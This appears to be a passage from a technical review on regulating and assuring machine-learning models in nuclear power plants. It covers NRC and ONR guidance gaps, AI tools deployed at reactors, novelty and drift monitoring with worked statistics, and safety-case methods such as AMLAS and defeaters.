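Regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting the agency's rules. The Southwest Research Institute examined the guides for the NRC, asking whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide was adequate for evaluating AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

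The largest category was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where guides imply that people do the work. Guides on safety-related software were adequate for both AI and other software, though they might need supplements. The institute generally found too little guidance for a reviewer to evaluate calculations that use AI.

The rules themselves were more flexible. Most require an action without specifying that a human must perform it, and most leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions include rules for modeling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), which require physics-based models with particular properties. A network like Najar and Wang's, which predicts the peak temperature of fuel tubes after a pipe break, presumably could not replace the required cooling calculation.

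The institute made six recommendations, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented for an NRC working group:

- guidance on data quality
- guidance on systematic testing and documentation that covers rare events
- guidance on fail-safe design and the detection of failures
- guidance on testing and documenting computations and predictions
- a study of other federal agencies' work
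- a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use

None of the institute's six recommendations calls for evidence that an explanation is correct. The recommendation on fail-safe design comes closest to monitoring a model's reasons, since the institute wanted systems to detect inputs very different from the training data and to flag anomalous outputs.

The review describes a standard practice of checking that errors on held-out data are similar to errors on the training data. Guidance on testing predictions would have to go further, because Najar and Wang's first network would easily pass this check even though samples from the same simulated accident may have been in both sets.

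The working group also expected a research letter on a tabletop exercise with two US national laboratories, Sandia and Argonne, to offer options for evaluating various uses of AI. Dennis does not mention explanations among its topics, but he cites earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a source of requirements for newer uses. An actual evaluation is stronger evidence of what the NRC accepts than a tabletop exercise, though older methods may not raise the same problems as a large neural network.

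### Guidance and its legal force

None of these exercises has created a binding requirement for learned models or their explanations. ONR states that its sandbox findings are not a formal regulatory position, and the NEA states that a RegLab does not endorse a technology or offer a shortcut through existing procedures.

The NRC working group compared nine options in September 2025. It preferred a technical report, a research letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff or a single regulatory guide for all AI. It rated the other four as less desirable: revising guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and making new rules. Only new rules would impose new legal requirements; the preferred documents inform or advise. The group recommended letting each technical area choose its own type of document, beginning with specific uses such as online monitoring.

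The NRC's strategic plan for AI covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Nuclear Engineering International describes plans for an additional strategy to identify and remove barriers to using AI. Much of this effort concerns the NRC's own office work. Its staff identified 61 potential uses there and judged that current AI tools suited 36 of them. Such a strategy may give reviewers useful experience with AI, but it does not specify what an applicant should submit.

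In the UK, ONR planned to finish a handbook by the end of 2026, but it is about how to run sandboxes. An IAEA technical document on the safety and security of AI was still in preparation when ONR published its sandbox report in April. Regulators nevertheless often discuss explanations. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* describes a panel where speakers from Canadian, German and US bodies stressed explainability, validation and measures of uncertainty. They also wanted international benchmarks, which would be a natural place to define tests of faithfulness.

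### Flexible rules and missing guidance

ONR argues that existing UK rules suit AI well because they mostly set goals. A licence holder has to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and the law mostly lets it choose how. The pilot gives this view some support. Participants chose entirely different topics for detailed discussion for each of its two applications, so a detailed rule written for one might have been useless for the other. The US experience with core cooling also shows how a specific rule can exclude a new method, regardless of its merits.

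Critics of relying on flexibility say it makes decisions difficult. According to Dennis, both the applicant and the evaluator find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete without guidance. In 2021, Adelard told ONR that the regulator's safety principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation and further reasoning before anyone could apply it to AI. A research report from Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM (2025), found a clear lack of guidance on which methods and data suit which applications.

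The second group has the better case on explanations. UK regulators judge whether a licence holder has met a goal partly by comparing its work with established good practice, and ONR acknowledges that good practice for nuclear AI is still emerging. Suppose a supplier submits SHAP charts as evidence that a model uses the right sensors. One reviewer might ask for the background data and a randomisation test, while another might accept the charts because they look physically reasonable. Both could claim to have followed the rules. A lack of guidance can therefore make decisions inconsistent. The licence holder still bears the burden of proof, so the lack of guidance is not permission. A short guide naming acceptable tests would reduce this inconsistency without prescribing a type of model or requiring new legislation.

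### Judgements without a licence application

In a sandbox, assessors judge whether a type of evidence would be enough if it existed. For the sludge model, they could discuss the proposed training data but could not check it for mislabelled samples, because nobody had collected it yet. In a real application, the applicant has to defend actual results, including disappointing ones, and the regulator takes responsibility for accepting them. ONR has said that an independent team will make any future decisions on AI, so a supplier cannot cite the sandbox as approval.

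The format also makes it hard to tell how reliable the assessors' judgement is. RegLab's workshop aimed to confirm a common understanding among participants. People influence each other over two days of discussion, so agreement among thirty of them at the end does not amount to thirty independent judgements. Participants who helped develop the mock case may also overlook its weaknesses.

A regulator could test its assessors with blind trials, much like those used for weld inspectors. Several teams would separately assess the same mock application, with flaws planted in it. One flaw might be a failure rate calculated by treating hourly readings as independent demands. Another might be an explanation method that gives the same chart after someone randomises the model's weights. The organisers would count the flaws each team found. They would also give some teams a sound application, to learn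 how often assessors reject good evidence.

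## Operating experience and monitoring in service

Operating plants can provide evidence that sandboxes and laboratories can't, because staff use a model on real equipment and may later find out whether it was right. So far, most operating experience comes from tools that search documents. Some comes from models that advise on equipment or reactor fuel, and very little concerns safety functions.

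### Uses in plants today

By autumn 2026, AI tools had been offered at nearly all of the 94 US reactors and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Many are language models that find old records and help staff with paperwork for the regulator. Atomic Canyon (2026) released one of them, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, to the North American fleet in August after six months of pilots. It uses industry documents to answer questions and finds reports of similar past events. A function to guide troubleshooting is still in development.

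IEEE Spectrum stresses that this assistant and the language models of another supplier, Nuclearn, give their output to people and are not used in plant operations. In July, however, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor data with work orders and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants use it and respond to alarms faster, but its announcement gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. A person still decides what to do, but advising on a live alarm is much closer to Bye's control loop than searching old reports is, so the boundary between these tools and plant operations is getting harder to draw.

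Counts of AI use depend on what is included. *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece from Fierce Network, counts only four US reactors with AI in live operation. For two of them, it lists predictive maintenance, fuel planning and core temperature monitoring. None of these uses shuts down a reactor or starts emergency cooling. Process plants have gone a little further. Bye, for example, describes a learned level controller in the chemical industry.

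Rian Bahran, a US official, told an IAEA symposium that future AI-assisted plants might need "human intervention" in less than 5% of normal operation, 404 Media reports. Years of experience with document-search tools would provide no evidence for that, because those tools don't control anything, and neither would a single success on a test rig. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory that found a faulty sensor at a sodium test facility, which its engineers took as a sign that it can be trusted in complex systems. One correct diagnosis in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%.

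### Forecasting a reactor's thermal limits

One model in commercial use has published error rates. It forecasts how close a boiling water reactor's core will come to the limit on heat produced per length of fuel rod. This limit protects the metal tube around the fuel. Engineers calculate the margin to the limit when they plan a fuel cycle. Once the reactor is running, monitoring software corrects the calculation with readings from neutron detectors in the core. The gap between the planned and corrected values changes unpredictably from cycle to cycle, so planners leave extra margin, which uses more fuel. If they leave too little, operators may have to reduce power.

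Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026), in *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, trained a neural network to predict the corrected values, using 11 fuel cycles from one reactor. They work for the supplier, Blue Wave AI Labs. They held out each of the last five cycles in turn and measured the errors, shown here in percentage points of the limit:

| Fuel cycle | Average error, usual calculation | Average error, model | Worst error, usual calculation | Worst error, model |
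|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.44 | 0.95 | 7.37 | 3.63 |
| B | 2.88 | 0.99 | 7.39 | 3.72 |
| C | 3.93 | 1.03 | 8.81 | 4.48 |
| D | 5.14 | 1.61 | 9.17 | 3.41 |
| E | 4.45 | 0.81 | 8.05 | 4.01 |

The model cut the average error by 72%, but its largest errors were still two to five times its average error. If it forecast 97% of the limit and was four points too low, the core would reach 101%, and operators would have to reduce power or move control rods. The monitoring software should detect the problem, so a bad forecast mainly costs money.

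The tests on cycles A to D were easier than real planning, because the training data included at least one later cycle. Only cycle E, which was still in progress, tested the model on data later than all of its training data. The average error for cycle E was the lowest of the five, which is encouraging, though the cycle was incomplete. Tunga and colleagues leave tests on combined data from several reactors to future work.

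A press release, *AI Accelerates Nuclear Industry Resurgence, Sparks 2nd Major Innovation Award*, claims that accuracy improved more than fourfold. The average errors in the table fall by a factor of 3.7 overall, although the release may describe a different version. In the same release, a manager at the plant operator Constellation says the predictions give engineers the confidence to order the right amount of fuel. Another operator, Southern Nuclear (2025), credits the tool with "unprecedented accuracy". A prospective buyer would learn more from the errors on cycle E than from either endorsement.

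### A drifting detector at Limerick

Blue Wave also supplies a tool that looks for faulty neutron detectors. Slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2025) list the problems the tool addresses: infrequent calibration, detectors that go offline without staff noticing, and premature replacement. NucNet explains that if enough detectors stop working correctly, the reactor reduces power or shuts down as a precaution.

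At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, one detector's reading drifted in 2023. Constellation used the tool to take the detector offline and avoided measures that would have reduced electricity output, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions*.

This use is close to a safety function because, in a boiling water reactor, the same detectors feed the averaged power signals that can trip the reactor. If the model wrongly identified a detector as faulty when it was correctly measuring a local rise in power, taking it offline would hide the rise and deprive the protection system of a good input. This kind of decision is an example of Bye's hidden link between off-line work and on-line safety. A diagnosis of "faulty sensor" also saves the plant money, so staff need a check independent of the model, such as a calibration with a movable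 probe.

### What "proven in use" means

In safety engineering, "proven in use" is an argument that a component's operating history shows dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for its job. IEC 61508 allows this argument for a specific configuration of a component. The old and new conditions of use must be the same or sufficiently close, and the records must be good enough to reveal dangerous failures.

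Suppose ten plants use the same fixed fouling model for four years. Each has four fouling episodes a year, and the model misses none. If the episodes are independent, these 160 successes support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model misses fewer than 1.9% of episodes. But if each plant retrains its copy every year, the plants have used 40 different models. The current version at any one plant has detected at most four episodes, which supports only the claim that it misses fewer than 53%.

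Forty good versions of a model are evidence for the training procedure that produced them, and could raise an assessor's confidence before new tests begin. They don't make the latest version proven in use, because one bad batch of labels could spoil that version without affecting the others.

Operating experience is weaker evidence for a model when it moves to another plant, even if its weights stay the same. For example, a thermal-limit model that has performed perfectly at one reactor has no operating experience with another reactor's fuel.

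Replacing a sensor is easier to overlook. The invented fouling score used earlier to compare deletion tests adds 0.2 for each °F of temperature rise. A new sensor that reads 2 °F high would add 0.4 to every score, which is the difference between a healthy rise of 14 °F and a fouled one of 16 °F. The software would be unchanged, and each reading would look normal.

### Finding the mistakes

A long record without known failures is weak evidence that a model is reliable if nobody could have found the failures. The thermal-limit model's predictions are checked automatically, because the monitoring software keeps calculating the corrected value during the cycle. A fouling model's predictions are checked mainly when it raises an alarm and a crew opens the waterbox. When it classifies a pump as healthy, nobody inspects the pump, and missed fouling may go unrecorded until the plant loses output.

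The plant can estimate how often the model misses fouling by inspecting a random sample of the pumps it classifies as healthy. If 59 inspections on separate occasions find no fouling, the plant can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the "healthy" reports are wrong. To check a document search tool in a similar way, someone has to repeat a sample of searches by hand and count the relevant reports that the tool left out.

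Before relying on a new model, staff can also run it alongside their existing practice and record its outputs without acting on them. Its mistakes then do no harm, and staff can compare its outputs with their own diagnoses. At a plant with only four fouling episodes a year, collecting enough cases for this comparison takes a long time.

### Idaho's test of novelty detection

Inspections may reveal a wrong prediction only weeks later, but novelty detection, which checks whether new data resemble the training data, can warn staff before anyone knows whether the prediction was right. Walker and colleagues tested it on three and a half years of pump data. Their models predicted the temperature of the motor's stator, its stationary part, from the water's temperature rise, two bearing temperatures, the motor current, the week of the year and the pump's health. The training data covered water temperature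 rises of 15 °F or less, and all 972 test readings were above that range.

Walker and colleagues measured how unusual each test reading was in three steps:

1. Rescale each input by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Find the nearest training reading by ordinary straight-line distance.
3. Take the largest difference between the two readings in any single input.

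For example, a new reading might differ from its nearest neighbour by 3 °F in temperature rise, 5 amps in current and 4 °F in bearing temperature. If the standard deviations are 1 °F, 5 amps and 8 °F, the rescaled differences are 3, 1 and 0.5. The distance is 3, and the display can show temperature rise as the unusual input.

The researchers tried a random forest and three support vector models, which fit a formula based on a measure of similarity between readings. Each model gave a 95% interval with every prediction. The table shows how often the interval contained the true temperature:

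| Distance from training data | Random forest | Linear | Polynomial | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 42.9% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| 5–10 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| 10–15 | 25.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Over 15 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 0% |

The random forest's errors tended to grow with distance. A forest averages temperatures from its training data, so it cannot predict a temperature above the highest in that data. The polynomial model's high percentages are not evidence that it predicted well, because its intervals for distant readings were too wide to be useful.

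The radial model's failure was harder to detect because its intervals stayed narrow around wrong answers. In its formula, a training reading at distance D influences the prediction in proportion to exp(−D²/2l²), where l is a fixed length. With l = 1, the influence at a distance of 5 is about four millionths of the influence at distance zero, so the model returns a default value far from the training data. Each interval came from the spread of 100 copies of the model, and the copies probably returned similar defaults, which would explain the narrow intervals.

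The study has no comparison with readings inside the training range, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from distance. The spread among copies also leaves out the ordinary scatter of readings, and the support vector intervals may have been too narrow everywhere. The distance bands are too coarse for a plant to use the table to choose an alarm threshold, because 5 standard deviations is already extreme for most inputs. Still, the results support the study's main conclusion that a model's stated confidence is not enough to justify a decision.

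Measuring distance one input at a time can also miss an unusual combination of inputs. Suppose two bearing temperatures have a correlation of 0.95, and a new reading has one a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below. Each temperature is ordinary by itself, only one standard deviation from a training reading in which both were average. The new reading's Mahalanobis distance from the average, which accounts for the correlation, is 6.3. It would be 1.0 if both temperatures were one standard deviation above average. Walker and colleagues discuss this measure but consider it harder to interpret.

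### Missed novelty and false alarms

A novelty monitor can fail to flag an unusual reading, or flag an ordinary one. The Idaho study measured only the first error. An isolation forest, which identifies readings that a few random splits separate from the rest, flagged 94% of the unusual test readings and missed about 58.

False alarms matter because ordinary readings far outnumber novel ones. Six pumps produce 52,560 hourly readings a year. If 50 of those are novel, a monitor that detects 94% of them flags 47. If it also flags 1% of the ordinary readings, it raises about 525 false alarms, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

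Failing to detect a novel condition is most serious in a control room, where operators may follow a confident diagnosis that has no basis in the training data. A false alarm makes them ignore sound advice and adds to the alarms they already have to handle. Requiring three unusual readings in a row would remove many brief false alarms. With hourly data, this delays the warning by two hours, which is acceptable for fouling but too long for a fast disturbance.

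A plant disturbance produces unusual readings, so a monitor that withdraws the model when readings are unusual will often do so just when operators most want its help. Withdrawing it is correct, but it means the plant's procedures and staffing can't depend on the model's advice being available.

When a warning appears, staff may need to decide whether another measurement is worth its cost. Walker and colleagues give a worked example with invented costs, in which new monitoring data lower the expected cost from 824.4 to 697.3, a saving of 127.1. Those totals include the costs of both actions open to staff after each diagnosis, although staff would take only one. If staff choose the cheaper action each time, as the study's formula requires, the expected cost falls from 143.2 to 107.2, a saving of 36. The example also assumes that the new data are reassuring, whereas a fair estimate would average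 over both reassuring and worrying results.

### Drift checks and fallback

Novelty detection tests each reading separately, whereas drift checks detect gradual change across readings. Walker and colleagues mention successively warmer summers and new kinds of fault as causes of drift. A simple check compares this July's readings with those from previous Julys in the training data, because comparing them with the whole year would raise an alarm every summer.

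Another check follows the model's errors, which can reveal a replaced sensor or a worn pump even when the readings look normal. For a model that predicts a temperature, a plant could keep a running total S of the daily errors e:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + e − 0.5)

If the average error shifts from zero to 1 °F, the total grows by 0.5 a day and passes an alarm limit of 4 in just over a week. A single error of 3 °F adds 2.5, which disappears within five days if the errors then return to zero. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects shifts in the other direction. An alarm shows that predictions and measurements have diverged, but staff have to find out whether the model, the sensor or the pump is the cause.

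Meanwhile the plant needs a fallback, so the display should remove the diagnosis, state why, and leave the conventional instruments and their alarms in view. Software that keeps the last good output on the screen is dangerous, because a pump could appear healthy for days after the model stopped working. Staff also need to practise diagnosis without the model so that they can do it when the model is unavailable.

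Fallback is harder when the model has already been used to justify smaller margins. In the earlier example, the model justified running the plant 10 °C below a temperature limit instead of 20 °C. Without the model, operators would have to restore the 20 °C margin, probably by reducing power, and plant staff should decide in advance how quickly to do so.

### When to revalidate

Drift alarms are one reason to revalidate a model, but a plant can anticipate many others. It should list the triggers for revalidation before the model enters service, when nobody yet has an interest in keeping a popular tool running. The explanations need their own triggers, because they can become misleading even when the model's accuracy stays the same.

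| Trigger | Check on the model | Check on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New test cases that developers have not used | Repeat the planted-cause and weight-randomisation tests |
| Move to another plant | Local faults and healthy readings from every season | Replace the background data and repeat the tests |
| Sensor replaced or recalibrated | Compare old and new readings, then rerun known cases | Compare that sensor's attributions before and after |
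| New operating or maintenance practice | Check that the fault labels still mean the same thing | Ask staff whether the named inputs still lead them to the fault |
| Novelty or drift alarms above a set rate | Find the cause before retraining | Test explanations on the new readings |
| New explanation software or background data | None, if the model is unchanged | Repeat all the explanation tests |

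Retraining a model after every drift alarm would be a mistake. If a sensor has drifted, a model retrained on its recent readings will learn the false values as normal, and the alarm will stop even though nobody has repaired the sensor.

The last row of the table is the easiest to forget. In a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, SHAP gives each input a share equal to its weight times the difference between its reading and its background average. If the weight on a bearing temperature is 0.02 per °F and hotter summers warm the bearing by 10 °F, its share rises by 0.2. An engineer might mistake this rise for a developing bearing fault, when in fact the background data are out of date. Updating them would remove the extra 0.2 and could suddenly reorder the chart beside an alarm, with no change in the model's diagnosis.

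## Combining the evidence in a safety case

People who want to use a learned model in a plant have to decide whether the proofs, tests, trials and records together justify relying on it. A safety case sets out the reasoning for a specific system, use and setting. Nuclear reviewers are familiar with safety cases, even where the technology is new. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy among the industries whose rules already require them.

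### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the monitor detects at least 80% of failing bearings". Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. If a monitor detected all 14 faults in a test, the argument must also include the claims that the faults were separate, that they were typical of the plant, and that the developers had never seen them.

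Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Boxes at the side hold context and assumptions. A reviewer who doubts an assumption, such as "staff still check each pump by hand every week", can trace which claims depend on it.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a bearing that failed last March without a warning from the monitor. An undercutting defeater removes support from a claim that may still be true. If two of the 14 test faults are found in the training data, the monitor may still perform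 as claimed, but the test no longer shows that it does.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for building such a case is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide what the learned component must do to keep the whole system safe, and in what setting.
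2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into requirements that someone can measure on the model, always including its performance and its robustness.
3. **Data.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one using the internal test data and log their decisions.
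5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on the verification data, or prove properties of it.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the complete system in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors they expect.

Each stage ends with an argument template that the team fills in, and the completed templates form the safety case for the component. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which works through a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 items of evidence in the output.

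The people who collect the verification data try to break the model and hide the data from its developers, who could otherwise train the model to avoid a particular failure without fixing the wider weakness. Labels also need care. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-scan model that made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled its labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. Specialists at a plant could settle disputed repair records the same way.

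AMLAS treats interpretability as a safety requirement only where the team can link it to a safety outcome. The guidance suggests testing interpretability by showing explanations to experts. For example, clinicians might try to interpret an eye-scan model's maps without seeing its diagnosis. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful would easily pass such a test, so a safety case that relies on faithful explanations needs further evidence.

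The method covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. A later paper from York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), takes a whole-system approach.

### A pump monitor that only advises

An invented example is a monitor for six cooling-water pumps at a river plant. Once an hour, a fixed model reads each pump's motor current, vibration and bearing temperatures. If it diagnoses a failing bearing, it ranks the readings that led to the warning and warns the maintenance staff, who decide what to do.

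The top claim is that staff who use the monitor are at least as likely as before to find a failing bearing in time. The operating domain is these six pumps with their present sensors, at steady power, with river water between 35 and 80 °F. The case has five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover all six pumps in every season, with correct labels | An audit of the data, with a second engineer relabelling a sample | The records list only the faults that staff noticed |
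| The monitor detects at least 80% of failing bearings and raises at most five false alarms a year | A blind trial on 14 separate faults, and a year of running without anyone acting on the output | The trial counts several readings from one fault as several faults |
| The explanation names the readings that produced the warning | Planted causes, randomised weights and direct changes to the inputs | The ranking stays the same when the weights are random |
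| Staff decide better with the display, including when the monitor is wrong | An experiment with and without the explanation, using some wrong diagnoses | Staff who see the explanation follow more of the wrong diagnoses |
| Staff learn promptly when the monitor leaves its domain or gets worse | Trials of the novelty and drift alarms, and inspections of randomly chosen "healthy" pumps | A replacement sensor reads high and no alarm responds |

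The figure of 14 faults comes from the same calculation used for the weld trials. A monitor that detects only 80% of faults has a 4.4% chance of detecting all 14.

One discovery can weaken several parts of the safety case at once. If repair crews often wrote down the wrong bearing, the labels are wrong, the blind trial is scored against wrong answers, and the drift alarm may compare new errors with a false baseline. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording such doubts. The form lists every part of the case that a doubt affects and the doubt's source, so that readers can tell an observed problem from an imagined one.

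The top claim could be false even if all five sub-claims hold. Staff who find the monitor reliable may gradually stop checking the pumps by hand, and those checks may have caught faults that the monitor misses. The safety case therefore needs either a rule that the hand checks continue, with records to show that they do, or evidence that the monitor can replace them.

### The same monitor with power to trip the pump

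The plant now lets the monitor stop a pump without human approval. The monitor can cause harm by leaving a failing pump running or by stopping healthy ones. The second risk is easy to underestimate. If six pumps draw from the same river and each is monitored by a copy of the same model, all six copies could wrongly flag healthy pumps during the same week of unusual river conditions. Losing several pumps at once can force a unit to shut down, as happened at Salem.

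Hourly readings would be too slow for a trip, so the monitor now runs once a minute. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 readings gives about five false alarms a year at hourly intervals, which staff can tolerate. At one-minute intervals it gives about 315 a year, although consecutive false alarms would often cause only one stop.

| Sub-claim | What changes when the monitor can trip the pump |
|---|---|
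| Data | The data must also cover start-ups, power changes and broken sensors, because nobody will screen out a silly diagnosis |
| Accuracy | Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 failing bearing in 100 takes 299 separate faults without a miss, and the false alarm rate must fall sharply |
| Explanation | Nobody reads it before the trip, but staff may use it to decide whether to restart the pump |
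| Display | It must show that the monitor acted and let staff override it |
| Monitoring | A check must block the monitor's output automatically, before the next decision |

Collecting 299 bearing faults would take 75 years at four faults a year. The safety case can instead rely mostly on a conventional barrier. Each bearing has a temperature switch with its own sensor, wired to stop the motor at a fixed limit whatever the monitor does. An interlock prevents the monitor from stopping more than one pump at a time.

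If the plant can accept one missed failure in 1,000, and the switch misses one in 100, the monitor has to detect nine out of ten of the failures that the switch misses. If the two fail independently, detecting 29 faults out of 29 would support that. If the switch alone achieves one in 1,000, the safety case doesn't have to include a claim about the monitor's detection rate. AMLAS allows for this by letting conventional redundancy reduce what has to be shown about the learned component. But a temperature switch works only for bearings that heat up before they break. If a bearing cracks while cool, the monitor or a different barrier, such as a vibration switch, has to detect the failure.

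In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) develop a safety argument for a learned controller backed up by a conventional one. A supervising program monitors the state of the plant and decides which controller is in charge. Where a separate safety function exists, they regard the learned controller mainly as a reliability problem, because its mistakes trigger the safety function and interrupt production. The safety argument then only has to show that the new parts cannot interfere with that function.

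Without a separate safety function, the plant has to support three claims:

- The supervisor detects that the plant is leaving its limits and hands over control in time.
- The conventional controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
- Neither the learned controller nor the supervisor can cause the conventional controller to fail.

The claim about timing depends on the process. A five-second handover leaves plenty of margin if a tank takes ten minutes to overflow, but a compressor surge may be over before the supervisor finishes its calculation.

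### How doubt adds up

Even when each sub-claim looks well supported, the combined claim can be weak. If the top claim needs all its sub-claims to be true, then:

confidence in all of them ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each)

Five sub-claims held at 95% confidence each carry 5% doubt, so the formula guarantees only 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% confidence that all five are true. This worst case occurs when no two sub-claims can be false together. If the same problem would make all five false together, the confidence is 95%. If the sub-claims are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

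To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the assessor would need to be 99% confident in each of the five. The argument that the five are sufficient is also uncertain, as the abandoned hand checks showed. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the five and in that argument, the guaranteed overall confidence is only 70%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both calculations on part of a case about whether an AI system could assist cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. With more ordinary confidence in the evidence, multiplication gave 20% for the whole, and summing the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. They state that this lower bound assumes the claims are independent, but only the multiplication needs that assumption.

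A 95% confidence level from a blind trial also can't be used directly in these formulas, because they require the probability that the claim is true, which statistical confidence does not give.

A supplier's claim is of little use unless it gives both the minimum detection rate and the statistical confidence in it. The same 14 detections support "at least 80%" at just over 95% confidence, but "at least 90%" at only 77%.

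### Evidence from the same data

When doubts overlap, the chance that at least one of several necessary claims is false is less than the sum of the individual doubts, but several pieces of evidence for a single claim support it less than they would if they were independent. For example, if the monitor has a serious flaw and each of two independent tests has a 90% chance of revealing it, both tests miss it 1% of the time. If half of each test's misses come from wrong labels in a shared set of records, both miss it 5.3% of the time. The second test then cuts the chance of missing the flaw roughly in half, rather than to a tenth.

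The Salem studies show how easily this happens, because tests on different pumps and model types all used fault dates from the same plant's records. A separate set of inspections would be more useful than another accuracy figure based on those records.

Explanations can also share a source of error with the accuracy test. If both rely on data from the same winter, the model scores well and the engineers recognise the pattern in the explanation chart because they saw it that winter. A second line of evidence should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, using different pumps, a different season, different people to label the faults and a different method of finding them.

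Barrett and colleagues needed probabilities for their safety case, so they used language models in place of the human experts in a Delphi exercise, a method for pooling expert judgements. They regard this process as more reproducible than asking people. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and language models trained on much of the same text may share a misconception, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among engineers from different plants.

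### Attempts to measure trustworthiness

Nuclear plants already quantify equipment reliability through probabilistic risk analysis, which identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bye expects the industry to keep using this analysis for systems that contain AI. He also thinks most modern methods for estimating human error will still work, because they start from the person's task rather than the technology. For the pump monitor, an analyst would need the probability that it misses a failing bearing and the probability that staff then also miss it. The second is harder to estimate because people who expect a warning may look less carefully.

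Safety cases mostly contain judgements, which are difficult to turn into probabilities. Gandossi and Simola attempted this in the nuclear field with a Bayesian framework for weld inspection. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, which counts how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, have been resolved. A case with 12 recorded defeaters, 11 of them resolved, scores 11|12. The score shows progress but doesn't reflect how serious the remaining defeater is, and a team could improve it to 21|22 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them.

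Probabilistic validation gives a more informative number where a model predicts something that instruments can measure. It suits digital twins, which are simulations updated with live data from a particular machine. Engineers choose an acceptable error and estimate how often the twin stays within it. If a twin's errors in predicting a pump's bearing temperature follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 °F and a standard deviation of 1 °F, its predictions are within 2 °F of the measured value 93% of the time. If wear in the pump raises the average error to 1.5 °F, the figure falls to 69%.

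The 93% therefore holds only for a pump in a certain condition. An assurance case for the twin has to combine it with claims that the temperature sensor is accurate, that the test covered the conditions in which staff will use the twin, and that someone will notice the wear. Some of these claims have no natural probability, so the overall conclusion is a judgement, even though one part of the case is a measurement.

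Barrett and colleagues report Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion that it may often be impossible to estimate reliable absolute probabilities for a whole case. Barrett and colleagues still found it useful to estimate the numbers, because doing so can improve the case. For the pump monitor, raising confidence in the labels from 80% to 95% would add 15 percentage points to the guaranteed total, while raising confidence in the display from 95% to 99% would add four. Plant staff can use that comparison to decide what to work on next, even if they don't trust the total.

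### Confirmation bias

A team that sets out to show that a monitor is safe tends to look for supporting evidence. The team may choose 14 obvious bearing faults for the trial and explain away the one the monitor missed. The tree diagram can make this worse, because a complete set of boxes looks convincing even when the evidence in them is weak.

The usual response is to assign someone to search for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the developer's organisation whose explicit goal is to find flaws. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes going a step further by building a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. Someone building a counter-case against the Salem models might claim that the models had learned the season, and then ask for their accuracy in summer alone, a figure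 that the team defending them had no reason to look for.

*Assurance 2.0* also treats a claim as unsupported while any doubt about it, called a defeater, is unresolved. Every claim above it, up to the top, then counts as unsupported too. The team can finish the case only by answering the doubt or by openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Accepting doubts lets bias back in, since a manager with a deadline may accept one that should have led to another test. But the acceptance is on record, and a regulator can ask who made it and why.

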